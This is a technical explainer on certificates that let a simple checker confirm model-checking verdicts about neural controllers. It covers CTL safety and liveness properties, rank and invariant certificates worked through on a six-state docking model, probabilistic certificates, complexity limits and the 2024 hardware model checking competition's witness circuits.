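# Certificates for safety and liveness verdicts about neural controllers

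## Neural controllers, temporal specifications and certificates

A neural controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical or software system and chooses the system's next action, for example to steer an aircraft or bring a small vehicle alongside a docking station. Testing covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. Model checking algorithms take a finite description of the system, account for every behaviour it allows, and give a verdict on whether a stated requirement holds. A certificate is data that comes with the verdict and lets a second, simpler program, the checker, confirm it without repeating the model checking.

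Much of the theory behind such certificates comes from work on communication protocols and computer hardware. It applies to neural controllers because a modelling step abstracts away the network, but that step also introduces many of the difficulties.

### The closed loop as a finite-state model

Engineers call the system under control the plant. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the network receives the plant's state and outputs an action, the action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. Ignoring wind and sensor noise, one step takes the state x to f(x, N(x)), where N is the network and f is the plant's dynamics. For the docking vehicle, x might consist of the distance to the station and the closing speed. Both are real numbers, so the loop has infinitely many states, but the algorithms below require a finite number.

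A common way around this is to divide the state space into cells, regions that each count as one state of the model. One cell might cover every situation in which the vehicle is four to five metres away and closing at 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second. The modeller draws a transition from cell c to cell d whenever the loop can get from some point of c to some point of d in a single step. Finding these transitions means bounding the network's output over a whole cell at once. The bounds are rarely exact, so a careful modeller includes every transition they do not rule out. The resulting model is an over-approximation, which contains every behaviour of the real loop and possibly some that the loop never shows. When the plant is a piece of software with a few discrete variables, it is easier to run the network on each state and record where it leads.

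The result is a labelled graph. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) defines it as a triple (S, R, P), where S is a finite set of states, R is the set of transitions, and P labels each state with the basic facts that are true there. Three labels are enough for the docking vehicle: crash, docked, and restart, which marks the states in which the vehicle has backed off to its starting position and can begin again. Every state must have at least one successor, so that each path through the graph goes on forever. A state in which the vehicle has docked for good has a transition back to itself.

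The triple does not contain the network's weights. They only help determine which transitions exist, so a model checker handles the graph like any other transition graph. A trained network usually returns the same action for the same input, but a cell often has several successors because different points in it move to different places and disturbances affect the plant's motion.

### Four formulas in CTL

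Computation tree logic, CTL for short, is a language for requirements on such branching graphs. Its temporal operators are pairs of letters. The first letter concerns paths: A for all paths from the current state, E for at least one. The second concerns time along the path: G for "at every state", F for "at some state, now or later". (CTL also has X for the next state and U for "until".)

Four formulas serve as examples. AG not crash means that no state on any path is labelled crash. AF docked means that every path eventually reaches a docked state, with no deadline. EF restart means that some path leads to a restart state. AG EF restart nests one operator inside another and means that from every state the vehicle can reach, some path leads to a restart state.

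AG not crash is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, and AF docked is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact by treating a property as a set of infinite executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to an execution that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to an execution that satisfies it. A recording of a crash therefore refutes AG not crash, but no finite recording can refute AF docked, because the vehicle might still dock after the recording ends.

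Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "Dock eventually, and do not crash before then". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They also observed that a safety proof relies on a condition that stays true at every step, while a liveness proof needs a quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as a number attached to each state that falls as the vehicle makes progress.

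EF restart and AG EF restart don't fit this scheme, because they claim only that paths exist. A vehicle can satisfy both and never restart. *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time* (Manolios and Trefler, 2001) extended the classification from executions to trees of executions, with universal and existential varieties to match A and E. For a controller, the meaning of these formulas also depends on what determines the path. If the branching in the model comes from gusts of wind, EF restart means that some sequence of gusts would bring the vehicle back to its start, which is much weaker than saying that the operator can send it back.

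Linear temporal logic (LTL) omits the path letters and states what must hold along every execution. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, judged this generally adequate for verifying existing programs, but saw a need for branching time when asserting that alternative paths exist, as AG EF restart does. Randour's lecture handout *Computation tree logic* uses the same pattern as an example of what LTL cannot express. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, presents a textbook example with two vending machines. One leaves the choice between soda and beer open after payment, and the other blocks one of the two buttons as soon as the customer pays. Both produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so no LTL formula over those events can tell them apart.

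### From listed states to sets of states

A CTL model checker evaluates the subformulas of a formula in order, starting with the shortest. For each subformula, it finds the set of states where that subformula is true, using the sets it has already found. The verdict is "yes" if every initial state is in the set for the whole formula.

AG f is equivalent to not EF not f, and AF f is equivalent to not EG not f, so EF and EG are enough for all four examples. For AG EF restart, the program first finds the restart states, then all states from which a restart state is reachable. The remaining states are stranded. The program then finds all states from which a stranded state is reachable, and the complement of that set contains the states that satisfy AG EF restart.

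Pre(Z) denotes the states that have at least one successor in the set Z. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026), a paper about a recent CTL model checker, gives the standard characterisation of the states satisfying EF p as the least fixpoint of Z = p ∪ Pre(Z), the smallest set that solves the equation. It can be computed by starting from the empty set and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The first round gives the states where p holds, the second adds those one step away, and the third adds those two steps away, until a round adds nothing. The smallest solution is needed because larger ones can include states that never reach p. For example, if the vehicle can only move back and forth between two cells and can never reach restart, the equation still holds with both cells in Z, because each has a successor in Z. The least solution correctly excludes them.

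EG p, "some path on which p holds forever", is the greatest fixpoint of Z = p ∩ Pre(Z). The computation runs in the other direction, starting from all states, removing those where p fails, and then repeatedly deleting states that have no successor left in the set. Every remaining state has a successor in the set, so a path from it can continue forever without leaving p. The greatest solution is needed because the empty set also solves the equation. AF docked is then the complement of EG not docked. In a finite graph, a path that avoids docking forever has to repeat states, so when AF docked fails there must be a reachable cycle in which the vehicle can hover without docking.

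Such a cycle need not be realistic, so a liveness verdict always depends on which infinite runs the modeller has ruled out. Clarke and colleagues checked the alternating bit protocol, a scheme for sending messages over an unreliable channel, on a graph of 251 states. Their delivery requirements came out false because the graph contained paths on which the channel lost or garbled every retransmission. When they restricted the check to paths that return to the initial state infinitely often, the requirements came out true. In the docking example, the equivalent of those faulty paths would be a run in which the headwind never drops.

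When the states are stored in a list, these checks take little time relative to the size of the list. Clarke and colleagues gave an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the number of states and transitions, and in 1986 they could check graphs of several hundred states in seconds. But the list itself can be too long, since 67 yes-or-no variables already give more than 10^20 combinations.

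In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) handled more states than that without listing them. They represented a state as an assignment of true or false to a set of variables, and a set of states as a Boolean function that returns true on exactly the members of the set. They also represented the transitions as a function, over two copies of the variables, one for the state before the step and one for the state after. They stored each function as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph in which each node tests one variable. To evaluate the function, one starts at the top, tests the variables in a fixed order, and follows the branch for each value until reaching 1 or 0. Identical subgraphs are stored only once. For example, the set of all states in which the first variable is true contains half of all possible states, but its BDD needs only one test.

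The fixpoint iterations work on BDDs just as they do on lists. To compute Pre(Z), the program conjoins the transition function with Z and then removes the "after" variables. For a given order of variables each function has exactly one BDD, so the program can check with almost no computation whether a round has changed anything. However, the size of a BDD depends heavily on the order of the variables, and Burch and colleagues conceded that BDDs do not prevent an explosion in every case. BDDs are also harder to audit, because a person cannot look through a BDD for 10^20 states as they could, with patience, look through a list of 251.

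### What a bare "yes" is worth

If a model checker answers "no" to AG not crash, it can print a path from an initial state to a crash, and anyone can replay that path on the model. *Certifying Model Checkers* (Namjoshi, 2001) points out that if the answer is "yes", the user gets only that answer and has to assume that the implementation is correct. A checker that missed part of the state space because of a bug could also print "yes".

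Namjoshi describes this asymmetry for linear-time properties. In CTL, it depends more on the path quantifiers, A and E, than on the verdict. For EF restart, a "yes" comes with a path to replay, while a "no" comes with nothing. For AG EF restart, a path settles neither answer. A "no" means that the vehicle can reach a stranded state. A path can show how the vehicle gets there, but not that the state is stranded, because that is a claim about every path onwards.

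Verification tools have contained mistakes in practice. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes testing verification software by fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of generated inputs. A tool named Equifuzz found soundness bugs, which can let a wrong design pass as correct, in major commercial equivalence checkers. Hardware companies rely on such checkers to sign off designs. The checkers' verdicts had not revealed the bugs, which the vendors have since fixed.

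An auditor who wants better grounds for a "yes" can run a second model checker on the same model. Agreement helps, particularly if different people wrote the two programs and chose different algorithms. But the second "yes" also comes without evidence the auditor can check, and both programs may share a file reader or a misunderstanding of the input format. The second checker also has to repeat the whole search, and adding processors may not make this much faster. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential*, found that for most fragments of CTL, parallel computing cannot be expected to bring a significant speedup.

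Another option is to prove once that the model checker is correct for all inputs. This gives a stronger guarantee than agreement between two unproved programs, and it requires no certificates. However, as Czerner and colleagues note, developers have to maintain the proof whenever they change the implementation, and model checkers become fast through continual changes.

The remaining option is to allow a model checker of any complexity and check its output. Heath and Miller (2015) propose this in *A framework for proof certificates in finite state exploration*. The model checker writes out its evidence as a formally defined document, and a trusted checker checks it. For AG not crash, the evidence can be an invariant, a set of states that contains the initial states and that no transition leaves. If the set also contains no crash state, the vehicle cannot crash in the model. On a listed graph,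 the checker confirms this by looking at each state and transition once. It computes no fixpoint and doesn't depend on how the model checker found the set. For the harder formulas, Namjoshi's certificates add ranks, and every condition is still local. A certificate that fails the check can reveal a bug in the model checker, even when the verdict is right.

*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) adopts two requirements from earlier work on certifying algorithms. It should be easy to prove that a correct certificate establishes the result, and easy to check a given certificate. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) adds, for hardware, that certificates should be simple enough for a fully verified checker and should preferably cover preprocessing. If a certificate does not cover preprocessing, the model checker might simplify the model incorrectly and then produce a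 valid certificate for the wrong model.

Even with a verified checker, the user must trust some other parts of the pipeline. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) gives an unusually frank list of these parts for its own pipeline, which proves that a planning problem has no solution. An outside model checker produces certificates, and a checker proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle verifies them. The user still has to trust Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the compiler and hardware, the parser that reads the problem, and an unverified program that first expands the problem. The user doesn't have to trust the model checker, which is by far the most intricate part, and this is probably the best short argument for certificates.

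### From the specification to the deployed controller

For a neural controller the list is longer, because the certificate covers only one of several steps. First, somebody writes a specification of what the system should do. AF docked is a poor rendering of "the vehicle should dock promptly", since it would accept a vehicle that docks after a thousand years. Somebody else builds the model, with its cells and transitions. The model checker then gives a verdict about that model and a certificate for the verdict. Finally, the deployed controller has to be the same network that was modelled, with the same weights and arithmetic, in a plant that behaves as the modeller assumed.

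The claims in this chain are easy to confuse. "The certificate is valid" means that the checker accepted it. If the checker is sound and read the right model and formula, the verdict is then true of the model. Showing that it is also true of the deployed controller requires a separate argument that connects the model to the closed loop, and that argument depends on the formula. If an over-approximation of the closed loop has no path to a crash, the closed loop has none either, but a path that satisfies EF restart in the over-approximation may not exist in the closed loop.

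This raises two questions about neural controllers. The first is how large the certificate gets. Czerner and colleagues point out that ordinary certificates, which the checker reads without querying the prover, have exponential length in the worst case unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A certificate that is too long to read is of little use to an auditor. The second question is whether what holds in the finite-state model also holds of the network, and shortening the certificate does not help answer it.

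## A six-state docking controller: a certificate written out in full

The model of the docking vehicle can be reduced to six states, few enough to write out every certificate and check it by hand. Four of the states, d4, d3, d2 and d1, represent the vehicle's distance from the station, and the vehicle starts at d4, the farthest. The other two states are dock and crash. From d4 and d3, the vehicle moves one or two states closer in each step, because each of these states includes both slow and fast approaches. From d2 onwards, it moves one state at a time. A docked vehicle stays where it is until an operator sends it back to d4, and a crashed vehicle stays crashed.

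Only d4 has the label restart and only dock has the label docked, so we can write the formulas with state names: AG not crash, AF dock and AG EF d4. EF restart is trivially true because the vehicle starts at d4. The model and the three certificates fit in one table.

| State | Successors | In the invariant | Rank for AF dock | Rank for AG EF d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d4 (initial) | d3, d2 | yes | 4 | 0 |
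| d3 | d2, d1 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| d2 | d1 | yes | 2 | 3 |
| d1 | dock | yes | 1 | 2 |
| dock | dock, d4 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| crash | crash | no | none | none |

No transition leads into crash from another state. The modelling step establishes this, and the certificates rely on it. If the bounds on the network's output over d1 had allowed a collision, the over-approximation would contain a transition from d1 to crash, and AG not crash would be false in the model.

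### Checking the three certificates

The certificate for AG not crash is the set of five states marked "yes". The checker confirms that the set contains d4, where every run begins, and does not contain crash. It then confirms that all eight transitions that start in the set also end in it: d4 to d3, d4 to d2, d3 to d2, d3 to d1, d2 to d1, d1 to dock, dock to dock, and dock to d4. Every run therefore stays in the set and never reaches crash. The checker ignores the ninth transition, from crash to itself, because it starts outside the set.

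This invariant is exactly the set of reachable states, but an invariant can be larger. If the model had another state, d5, with a transition to d4 and no transitions leading into it, the certificate could include d5 or leave it out. This choice hardly matters with six states, but in a large model, a superset of the reachable states, such as "every state in which the vehicle is slower than its distance allows", may be much easier to write down than the exact set.

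An invariant alone cannot prove AF dock, because a vehicle could hover forever without leaving the invariant. The certificate therefore gives each state a number, its rank, and the checker confirms that the rank falls on every transition until the vehicle docks. On the six transitions that start before dock, the rank goes from 4 to 3, 4 to 2, 3 to 2, 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. The two transitions out of dock are exempt because the vehicle has already satisfied the formula. The rank is a whole number that starts at 4 and cannot go below 0, so it can fall at most four times. The vehicle must therefore dock within four steps of the model, a deadline that the formula itself does not set. The state crash has no rank and could not have one, because its only transition leads back to itself and so cannot lower the rank.

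AG EF d4 needs both kinds of evidence. The invariant shows that the vehicle never leaves the five states, and the ranks in the last column show that d4 is reachable from each of them. The condition on these ranks is weaker than the one for AF dock. Every state except d4 must have at least one successor with a lower rank, but its other successors can have any rank. The certificate can list the chosen successors so that the checker doesn't have to search for them: d4 for dock, dock for d1, and d1 for both d2 and d3. The transition from d3 to d2 stays at rank 3, which would invalidate a certificate for AF but is allowed here. Following the chosen successors from any of the five states leads to d4 in at most three steps.

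The vehicle may not take the chosen successor, though. Whether it goes from d3 to d1 or to d2 depends on its exact speed within the cell, which the operator does not control. The ranks for AF dock show that the vehicle docks whichever way it goes, and once it has docked, the operator can send it back. So for this model the reading "the operator can always get the vehicle back to its start" is correct, but justifying it requires two certificates.

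### When a rank is wrong

If a bug in the model checker changed the AF rank of d2 from 2 to 3, the transition from d4 to d2 would still pass, since 4 is greater than 3, and so would the one from d2 to d1. The transition from d3 to d2 would fail because both states would have rank 3. The checker would reject the certificate and could report which transition failed. The verdict would still be correct, because AF dock is true of the model, but this proof of it would be invalid. If the bug instead changed the rank of d4 to 9, every comparison would still succeed, and the only effect would be a looser deadline of nine steps.

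Suppose a headwind can push the vehicle from d1 back to d2, and the model contains that transition. If a faulty model checker overlooks it and wrongly reports that AF dock is true, the certificate checker will reject any choice of ranks offered as proof. The transition from d2 to d1 requires d2 to have the higher rank, but the new transition requires d1 to have the higher rank. The other two certificates remain valid without changes, because the new transition stays inside the invariant and d1 still has dock as a lower-ranked successor.

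If the modeller forgets the headwind, however, the transition is missing from the model and the checker accepts the original ranks. The certificate is valid and the verdict is true of the model, but the real vehicle may still hover between d1 and d2 until its fuel runs out.

### Certificates for any formula

The docking certificates use a separate construction for each of AG, AF and EF inside AG. Namjoshi gave a general construction for the mu-calculus, a logic that contains CTL and LTL and writes fixpoints explicitly in its formulas. In this logic, AG EF d4 becomes a greatest fixpoint with the least fixpoint for EF d4 inside it.

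A proof in this system follows the parts of the formula, which Namjoshi represents as the states of a small automaton. For each part the proof supplies an invariant, meaning a set of model states for which that part holds, and a rank for every state in the set. The checker then tests three conditions:

1. Every state in an invariant has a rank.
2. The initial state belongs to the invariant for the whole formula.
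3. From each state in an invariant, the successors that the formula calls for (all of them for A, at least one for E) belong to the invariant for whatever remains to be shown, and the rank falls for as long as a least fixpoint is waiting for its event.

The model checker gets the ranks from work it already does. When it computes EF d4, the first round finds d4, the second adds dock, the third adds d1, and the fourth adds d2 and d3. If it records the round in which each state first appears, counting from zero, it has the ranks 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 from the table. A state's rank for EF p is the length of its shortest path to p. The ranks for AF dock come from a similar computation that adds a state only when all its successors are already in the set. This computation adds d1, d2, d3 and d4 one at a time, and each state's rank is the length of its longest route to dock.

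A rank may rise again after the awaited event has happened. Namjoshi's example is a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and must pass through 0 infinitely often. The ranks fall as the counter approaches its return to 0 and jump back up when the next cycle begins. Likewise, the docking vehicle's AF ranks fall from 4 to 0, and an operator's command raises the rank back to 4. Together with the invariant, the same ranks therefore prove the stronger formula AG AF dock, which requires the vehicle to dock again after every departure.

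The construction also yields a proof when the formula is false, which is needed for a "no" to AG EF d4 because a path is not enough evidence. Suppose the operator's command stops working, so that dock leads only to itself. AG EF d4 is then false, and its negation, EF AG not d4, needs a proof. The set d3, d2, d1 and dock is an invariant that proves the inner part, AG not d4, because it does not contain d4 and no transition leaves it. The step from d4 to d3 enters this set, which proves the outer EF. An auditor can check both parts by eye. To avoid running the model checker twice, Namjoshi has it record the intermediate sets of both the least and the greatest fixpoints, then use the ones the outcome requires. He implemented a prototype for linear-time properties in COSPAN, a symbolic model checker.

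### Certificates as strategies in a game

A second general construction does not use the numbers. *Certification for μ calculus with winning strategies* (Hofmann and Rueß, 2013) treats whether a formula holds as a game between a proponent, who defends the formula, and an opponent, who attacks it. Each position consists of a model state and a part of the formula. The proponent chooses the next move at "or" and "some successor", and the opponent chooses at "and" and "all successors". In the game for AG EF d4, the opponent steers the vehicle along any allowed transitions and at some point hands over control. The proponent must then steer the vehicle from that state to d4.

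The game needs a rule for who wins plays that go on forever. Each least fixpoint gets an odd number and each greatest fixpoint gets an even one. If an inner fixpoint refers back to an outer one, the outer one gets the larger number. The proponent wins an infinite play if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even, which makes this a parity game. The rule treats the two kinds of fixpoint differently because a play may go round a greatest fixpoint forever, as AG requires, but if it goes round a least fixpoint forever, the event that fixpoint requires never happens.

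In such games a winning player can always win with a strategy that depends only on the current position. The certificate is therefore a table with one move for each position where the proponent has a choice. For the EF part of AG EF d4, these moves are the successors chosen earlier. To test the strategy, the checker deletes all the proponent's other moves and searches the remaining graph for a reachable cycle whose largest number is odd. If there is none, the strategy wins. The search splits the graph into strongly connected components (groups of positions that can all reach one another) and takes low polynomial time.

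The cycle check is necessary because a strategy can stay among good states and still lose. Hofmann and Rueß show this with two states, one of which has a transition to itself and another to a goal state. EF goal holds in both states, but a strategy that always picks the self-loop never reaches the goal. The same can happen at dock. If the certificate lists dock as its own chosen successor, the vehicle stays there forever, even though it could return to d4. The cycle check finds this loop, and a rank check would also reject it, because the rank stays at 1 instead of decreasing.

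If the certificate gives ranks, the checker only compares numbers on individual transitions, which makes it very simple. A certificate that gives a strategy leaves out the numbers, but its checker has to search a graph. The search algorithm is standard, but it must also be implemented correctly. Hofmann and Rueß planned to write their checker as a function in the proof assistant PVS and verify it there.

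They bound the space for their certificates by a constant times |S|²|φ|², where |S| is the number of states and |φ| is the length of the formula. Earlier methods, by contrast, could produce proofs exponentially large in the number of states. The bound also covers memory used during the computation, which may hold about |φ| partial strategies at once. The finished table has at most one entry for each position, and the number of entries grows roughly with |S| times |φ|.

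### Certificates as logical proofs

*SCTL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) turns CTL model checking into proof search in a sequent calculus, where each line of a proof follows from the lines above it by a fixed rule. A formula has an SCTL proof exactly when it is true in the one given model, whereas an ordinary logical proof shows that a formula is true in every model. By the two rules for AF, a state satisfies AF dock if it is dock or if all its successors satisfy AF dock. EG concerns an infinite path, so a further rule keeps the proof finite by closing it as soon as the path returns to a state it has already visited.

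For the docking vehicle, the proof of AF dock is a tree with d4 at its root and three branches, one for each route to dock. Without sharing between branches, the tree has ten nodes but only five distinct states. If the vehicle instead started at d40 and could move one or two marks at a time until it reached d2, the tree would have more than 100 million branches, while the rank table would have 41 rows. Heath and Miller remark that sequent proofs are often huge. In their framework, the model checker supplies only a familiar object, such as a path or a set of reachable states, and the checker reconstructs the formal proof from it.

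Jiang and colleagues' tool, SCTLProV, records the states it has visited, so its search time grows only with the length of the formula times the number of states. It explores the model as needed, stops when it has settled the question, and outputs a proof of the formula or of its negation. SCTL extends CTL with relations between states. In one of their examples, an unmanned vehicle on another planet must, from every position, eventually get more than a given distance away from that position. Ordinary CTL has no convenient way to express this, because its formulas cannot refer back to an earlier state.

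A proof meant for a machine may be hard for a person to follow. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026) describes an explicit-state method that records, without extra computation, why the model checker marked each part of the formula true or false in each state. The display shows the formula's structure and these marks inside every state. For a model of a few dozen states, this display is probably the most useful form of evidence for an engineer. An engineer can see from it, for example, that a requirement holds only because its triggering condition never occurs.

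### Models with probabilities

So far, each transition has been either possible or impossible. In a Markov decision process, each state has one or more actions, and each action leads to successor states with given probabilities. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates that store one value for each state, which a checker can verify by testing inequalities state by state.

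Suppose we change the docking model so that docking is final and, from d1, the vehicle docks with probability 0.98, drifts back to d2 with probability 0.01 and crashes with probability 0.01. To certify that the risk of a crash is at most 1.1 per cent, we assign 1 to crash, 0 to dock and 0.011 to each of the four distances. The value of every state other than crash must be at least the average of its successors' values, weighted by probability. At d1 that average is 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.011 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01011, which is below 0.011. At the other distances, the average and the state's value are both 0.011. All the inequalities hold, so the checker can confirm the bound without solving any equations.

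A lower bound on the probability of docking is harder to certify, for the same reason that AF dock was harder than AG not crash. The inequalities now run the other way, and a table that gives every state the value 1 satisfies all of them, even at crash, where the average over successors is just the value of crash itself. To exclude such tables, the certificate adds ranks that measure the distance to dock, and only states with a finite rank may have a value above zero. Since crash is its own only successor, its rank would have to be at least one higher than itself, so its rank must be infinite and its value zero. If a state has several actions, the conditions take the maximum or the minimum over them, depending on whether the bound is for the best or the worst choice of actions.

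Chatterjee and colleagues added these certificates to the probabilistic model checker Storm and proved a checker correct in Isabelle/HOL. Together, two of their algorithms produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark instances. The verified checker finished within a few seconds on models of up to about 100,000 states, and usually within 30 seconds on models of up to about a million. It spent much of that time reading the file. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, tiny rounding errors broke inequalities that should hold exactly, and many certificates failed until the team changed the rounding and the iteration. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the team's additions to Storm. The parser and the program that builds the model from its description remain unverified.

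### Polynomial in what?

All these certificates are small and quick to check relative to the list of states. But when the model is such a list, CTL model checking is also quick, as Clarke and colleagues showed. A checker that reads a rank table still has to visit every state and look at its transitions, so it cannot save much time over model checking. In work by Chatterjee and colleagues, verified checking roughly doubled the total running time on the instances it could complete.

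For a listed model, the main benefits of a certificate are simplicity and independence. The checker for the docking example needs a loop and a comparison, and it shares no code with the model checker. It may also gain some speed from parallel hardware. The comparisons in a rank table do not depend on one another, so a thousand processors can each take a thousandth of the transitions. Beyersdorff and colleagues found that parallel hardware probably does little for CTL model checking itself.

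Models of real controllers are usually given as a circuit or program that describes how a handful of variables change in one step, rather than as a list of states. The states are all the combinations of the variables' values. If there are six variables, perhaps three for position and three for velocity, and the range of each is divided into 100 cells, the model has 100⁶, or 10¹², states. A table of ranks with one byte per state would take up a terabyte, and one byte can only hold ranks up to 255. At its pace of a million states in 30 seconds, the verified checker for Markov decision processes would need almost a year. A seventh variable would multiply the number of states, the size of the table and the checking time by 100. Yet a single state of the six-variable model fits into 42 bits, seven for each variable, and the program may be only a few pages long.

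A certificate can sometimes be as compact as the model. Namjoshi considers a counter with m bits and the false claim that its value increases at every step. The claim fails only when the counter wraps around to zero, so a counterexample has to run through all 2^m values first, which takes more than four trillion steps for 42 bits. The proof that the claim fails is much shorter. It assigns to the value c the rank 2^m − 1 − c, the number of steps left before the wrap. If the bits of the value and the rank are interleaved, the BDD for this rule grows linearly with m. Hardware verification relies on this kind of compression, with invariants written as circuits. But it works only if the states follow a pattern and the model checker finds it.

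### Why some models probably have no short certificate

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any format can provide a short certificate for every true verdict. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These bounds are polynomial in the size of the input, which is now the circuit or program and the formula, instead of the list of states.

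CTL model checking on such compact models is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE translates into it efficiently. A computer with n bits of memory has up to 2^n configurations, and a small circuit can describe how one configuration leads to the next. The computer accepts its input exactly when EF accept holds in the model that this circuit describes. Even a plain EF formula can therefore encode any computation that fits into the memory, including one that runs for exponentially many steps.

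If every true CTL verdict on a compact model had a certificate of polynomial length that a checker could test in polynomial time, CTL model checking on compact models would be in NP. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to this one, so NP would equal PSPACE. Nobody has ruled this out, but very few complexity theorists believe it.

The difficulty remains even if we require only that the vehicle not crash within k steps, where k is small. A violation has a short certificate, a path of at most k steps, but safety may not have one. Suppose the environment sets n switches in the first step, and the vehicle crashes in the second exactly when the switches satisfy some Boolean formula. The vehicle is safe if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding unsatisfiability is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. If every safe model of this kind had a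 short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which is also doubtful.

The obvious candidates, truth tables and resolution proofs, are too long. Czerner and colleagues point out that a checker cannot read a formula's complete truth table in time polynomial in the size of the formula, nor can it read a resolution proof, which derives a contradiction from the formula step by step. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* that resolution proofs for complex problems can run to petabytes in practice.

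These arguments concern the worst case over all models, so a particular controller may still have a short certificate. A well-designed controller may have a simple invariant, since its designers presumably had some reason to think it safe. The arguments also apply only when the checker reads a fixed document without questioning the prover. A checker that can ask random questions can avoid the limit if a tiny probability of error is acceptable.

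## The hardware model checking competition: certificates as circuits

The worst-case arguments don't show how long certificates are for the models that engineers check in practice. Most of the evidence on this comes from the Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC), in which research groups run their model checkers on the same few hundred circuits under the same limits. The competition began in 2007, and in 2024 the organisers made certificates compulsory in one track for both "yes" and "no" verdicts. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu et al., 2025) describes the format and analyses the results.

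The descriptions of the new benchmarks cover processor cores, pairs of circuits to compare, and translated programs, but no neural controllers. However, a modeller can also write the finite-state model of a closed loop as a circuit, which the same tools can then process.

### Models as circuits

A model in this track consists of AND gates, inverters and latches. A latch stores one bit from one step to the next, and the values of all the latches make up the state. Each latch has a reset function, which gives its starting value, and a transition function, which computes its next value from the current latches and the inputs. Inputs can take any value at any step, which lets a circuit express branching. For example, an input could decide whether the docking vehicle moves from d3 to d2 or to d1. An output, the property P, is true in the good states. The verdict "safe" means that P is true in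 every reachable state, or AG P in CTL.

The six-variable controller model with 10¹² cells would need only 42 latches. The number of gates is harder to predict because it depends on how regularly the closed loop behaves from cell to cell. A circuit that amounts to a lookup table over all the cells would be useless.

### The five conditions

If the property fails, the certificate is a trace, and a simulator replays it. If the property holds, the certificate is a second circuit, the witness circuit. It has its own latches, reset and transition functions, and its own property P′. It usually shares some latches with the model. The checker tests five conditions:

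1. Reset: starting values that the model allows for the shared latches are also starting values in the witness.
2. Transition: whenever the shared latches take a step that the model allows, the witness allows that step as well.
3. Property: wherever P′ is true, P is true.
4. Base: P′ is true in every starting state of the witness.
5. Step: if P′ is true before a step of the witness, it is true after the step.

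(Models can also carry constraints, which exclude some states from consideration. The full conditions take these into account.)

To see why the five conditions imply safety, suppose that the model could reach a bad state in n steps. By the reset condition, the witness can start with the same values in the shared latches, and by the transition condition it can then follow the model step by step. P is false at the end of this run, so by the property condition P′ is false there too. But the base condition makes P′ true at the start and the step condition keeps it true, so the model cannot reach the bad state. The base and step conditions make P′ an invariant of the witness, in the same sense as the five-state set for the docking vehicle. The other three conditions ensure that this invariant also proves the model safe.

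The checker also confirms that the witness's reset functions have no circular dependencies. Without this rule, a witness could contain a latch whose starting value is defined as its own negation. Such a circuit has no starting state, so the base condition would hold trivially and the certificate would prove nothing.

*Towards Compositional Hardware Model Checking Certification* (Yu, Froleyks and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a four-bit circuit that starts at 1110 and whose last bit never changes. While that bit is 0, the circuit shifts left, through 1100 and 1000 to 0000. If the last bit were 1, the other three bits would count upwards and reach 1111. The property P is that at least one bit is 0. P holds, but it fails the step condition on its own, because 1101 satisfies it and leads to 1111. State 1101 is unreachable, but the witness has to establish that before the checker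 can dismiss the step.

One latch is enough for a witness here. It is a copy of the last bit that starts at 0 and keeps its value. P′ is true when this latch is 0. All five conditions are easy to confirm by hand, and the witness stays the same size if the circuit grows to a thousand bits. The witness leaves out the shifting because safety does not depend on it.

A model checker may not find this witness. Many tools use k-induction, which shows that the first k states are good and that k good states in a row always lead to another good one. In this circuit, seven good states in a row can lead to 1111, so k has to be 8, and for n bits it has to be 2ⁿ⁻¹. Yu and colleagues note that a certificate built directly from the k-induction proof is then exponentially large. They avoid this by using the fact that every bit settles at 0 after a few steps to simplify the circuit. The size of a certificate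 thus depends on the method that produced it and the certificate format, as well as the model. Versions of the format before 2024 required the witness to contain the whole model, which rules out the one-latch witness.

### Results from 2024

The 2024 track had 319 benchmarks, 250 of them new. Nine model checkers had up to an hour for each benchmark on a 16-core machine, and the certificate checker, Certifaiger, had up to ten hours for each certificate. An answer counted only if Certifaiger accepted its certificate.

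The winner, ric3, solved 248 benchmarks. Validating all its results added 34% to its running time. About 2% of that extra time went to replaying traces and the rest to witness circuits. According to the results page of HWMCC (2024), validation took about four hours for ric3's answers, more than ten hours for the 217 answers from the tool pavy, and less than 15 minutes for the 152 from mc-zhulf, which may have solved mostly easier problems.

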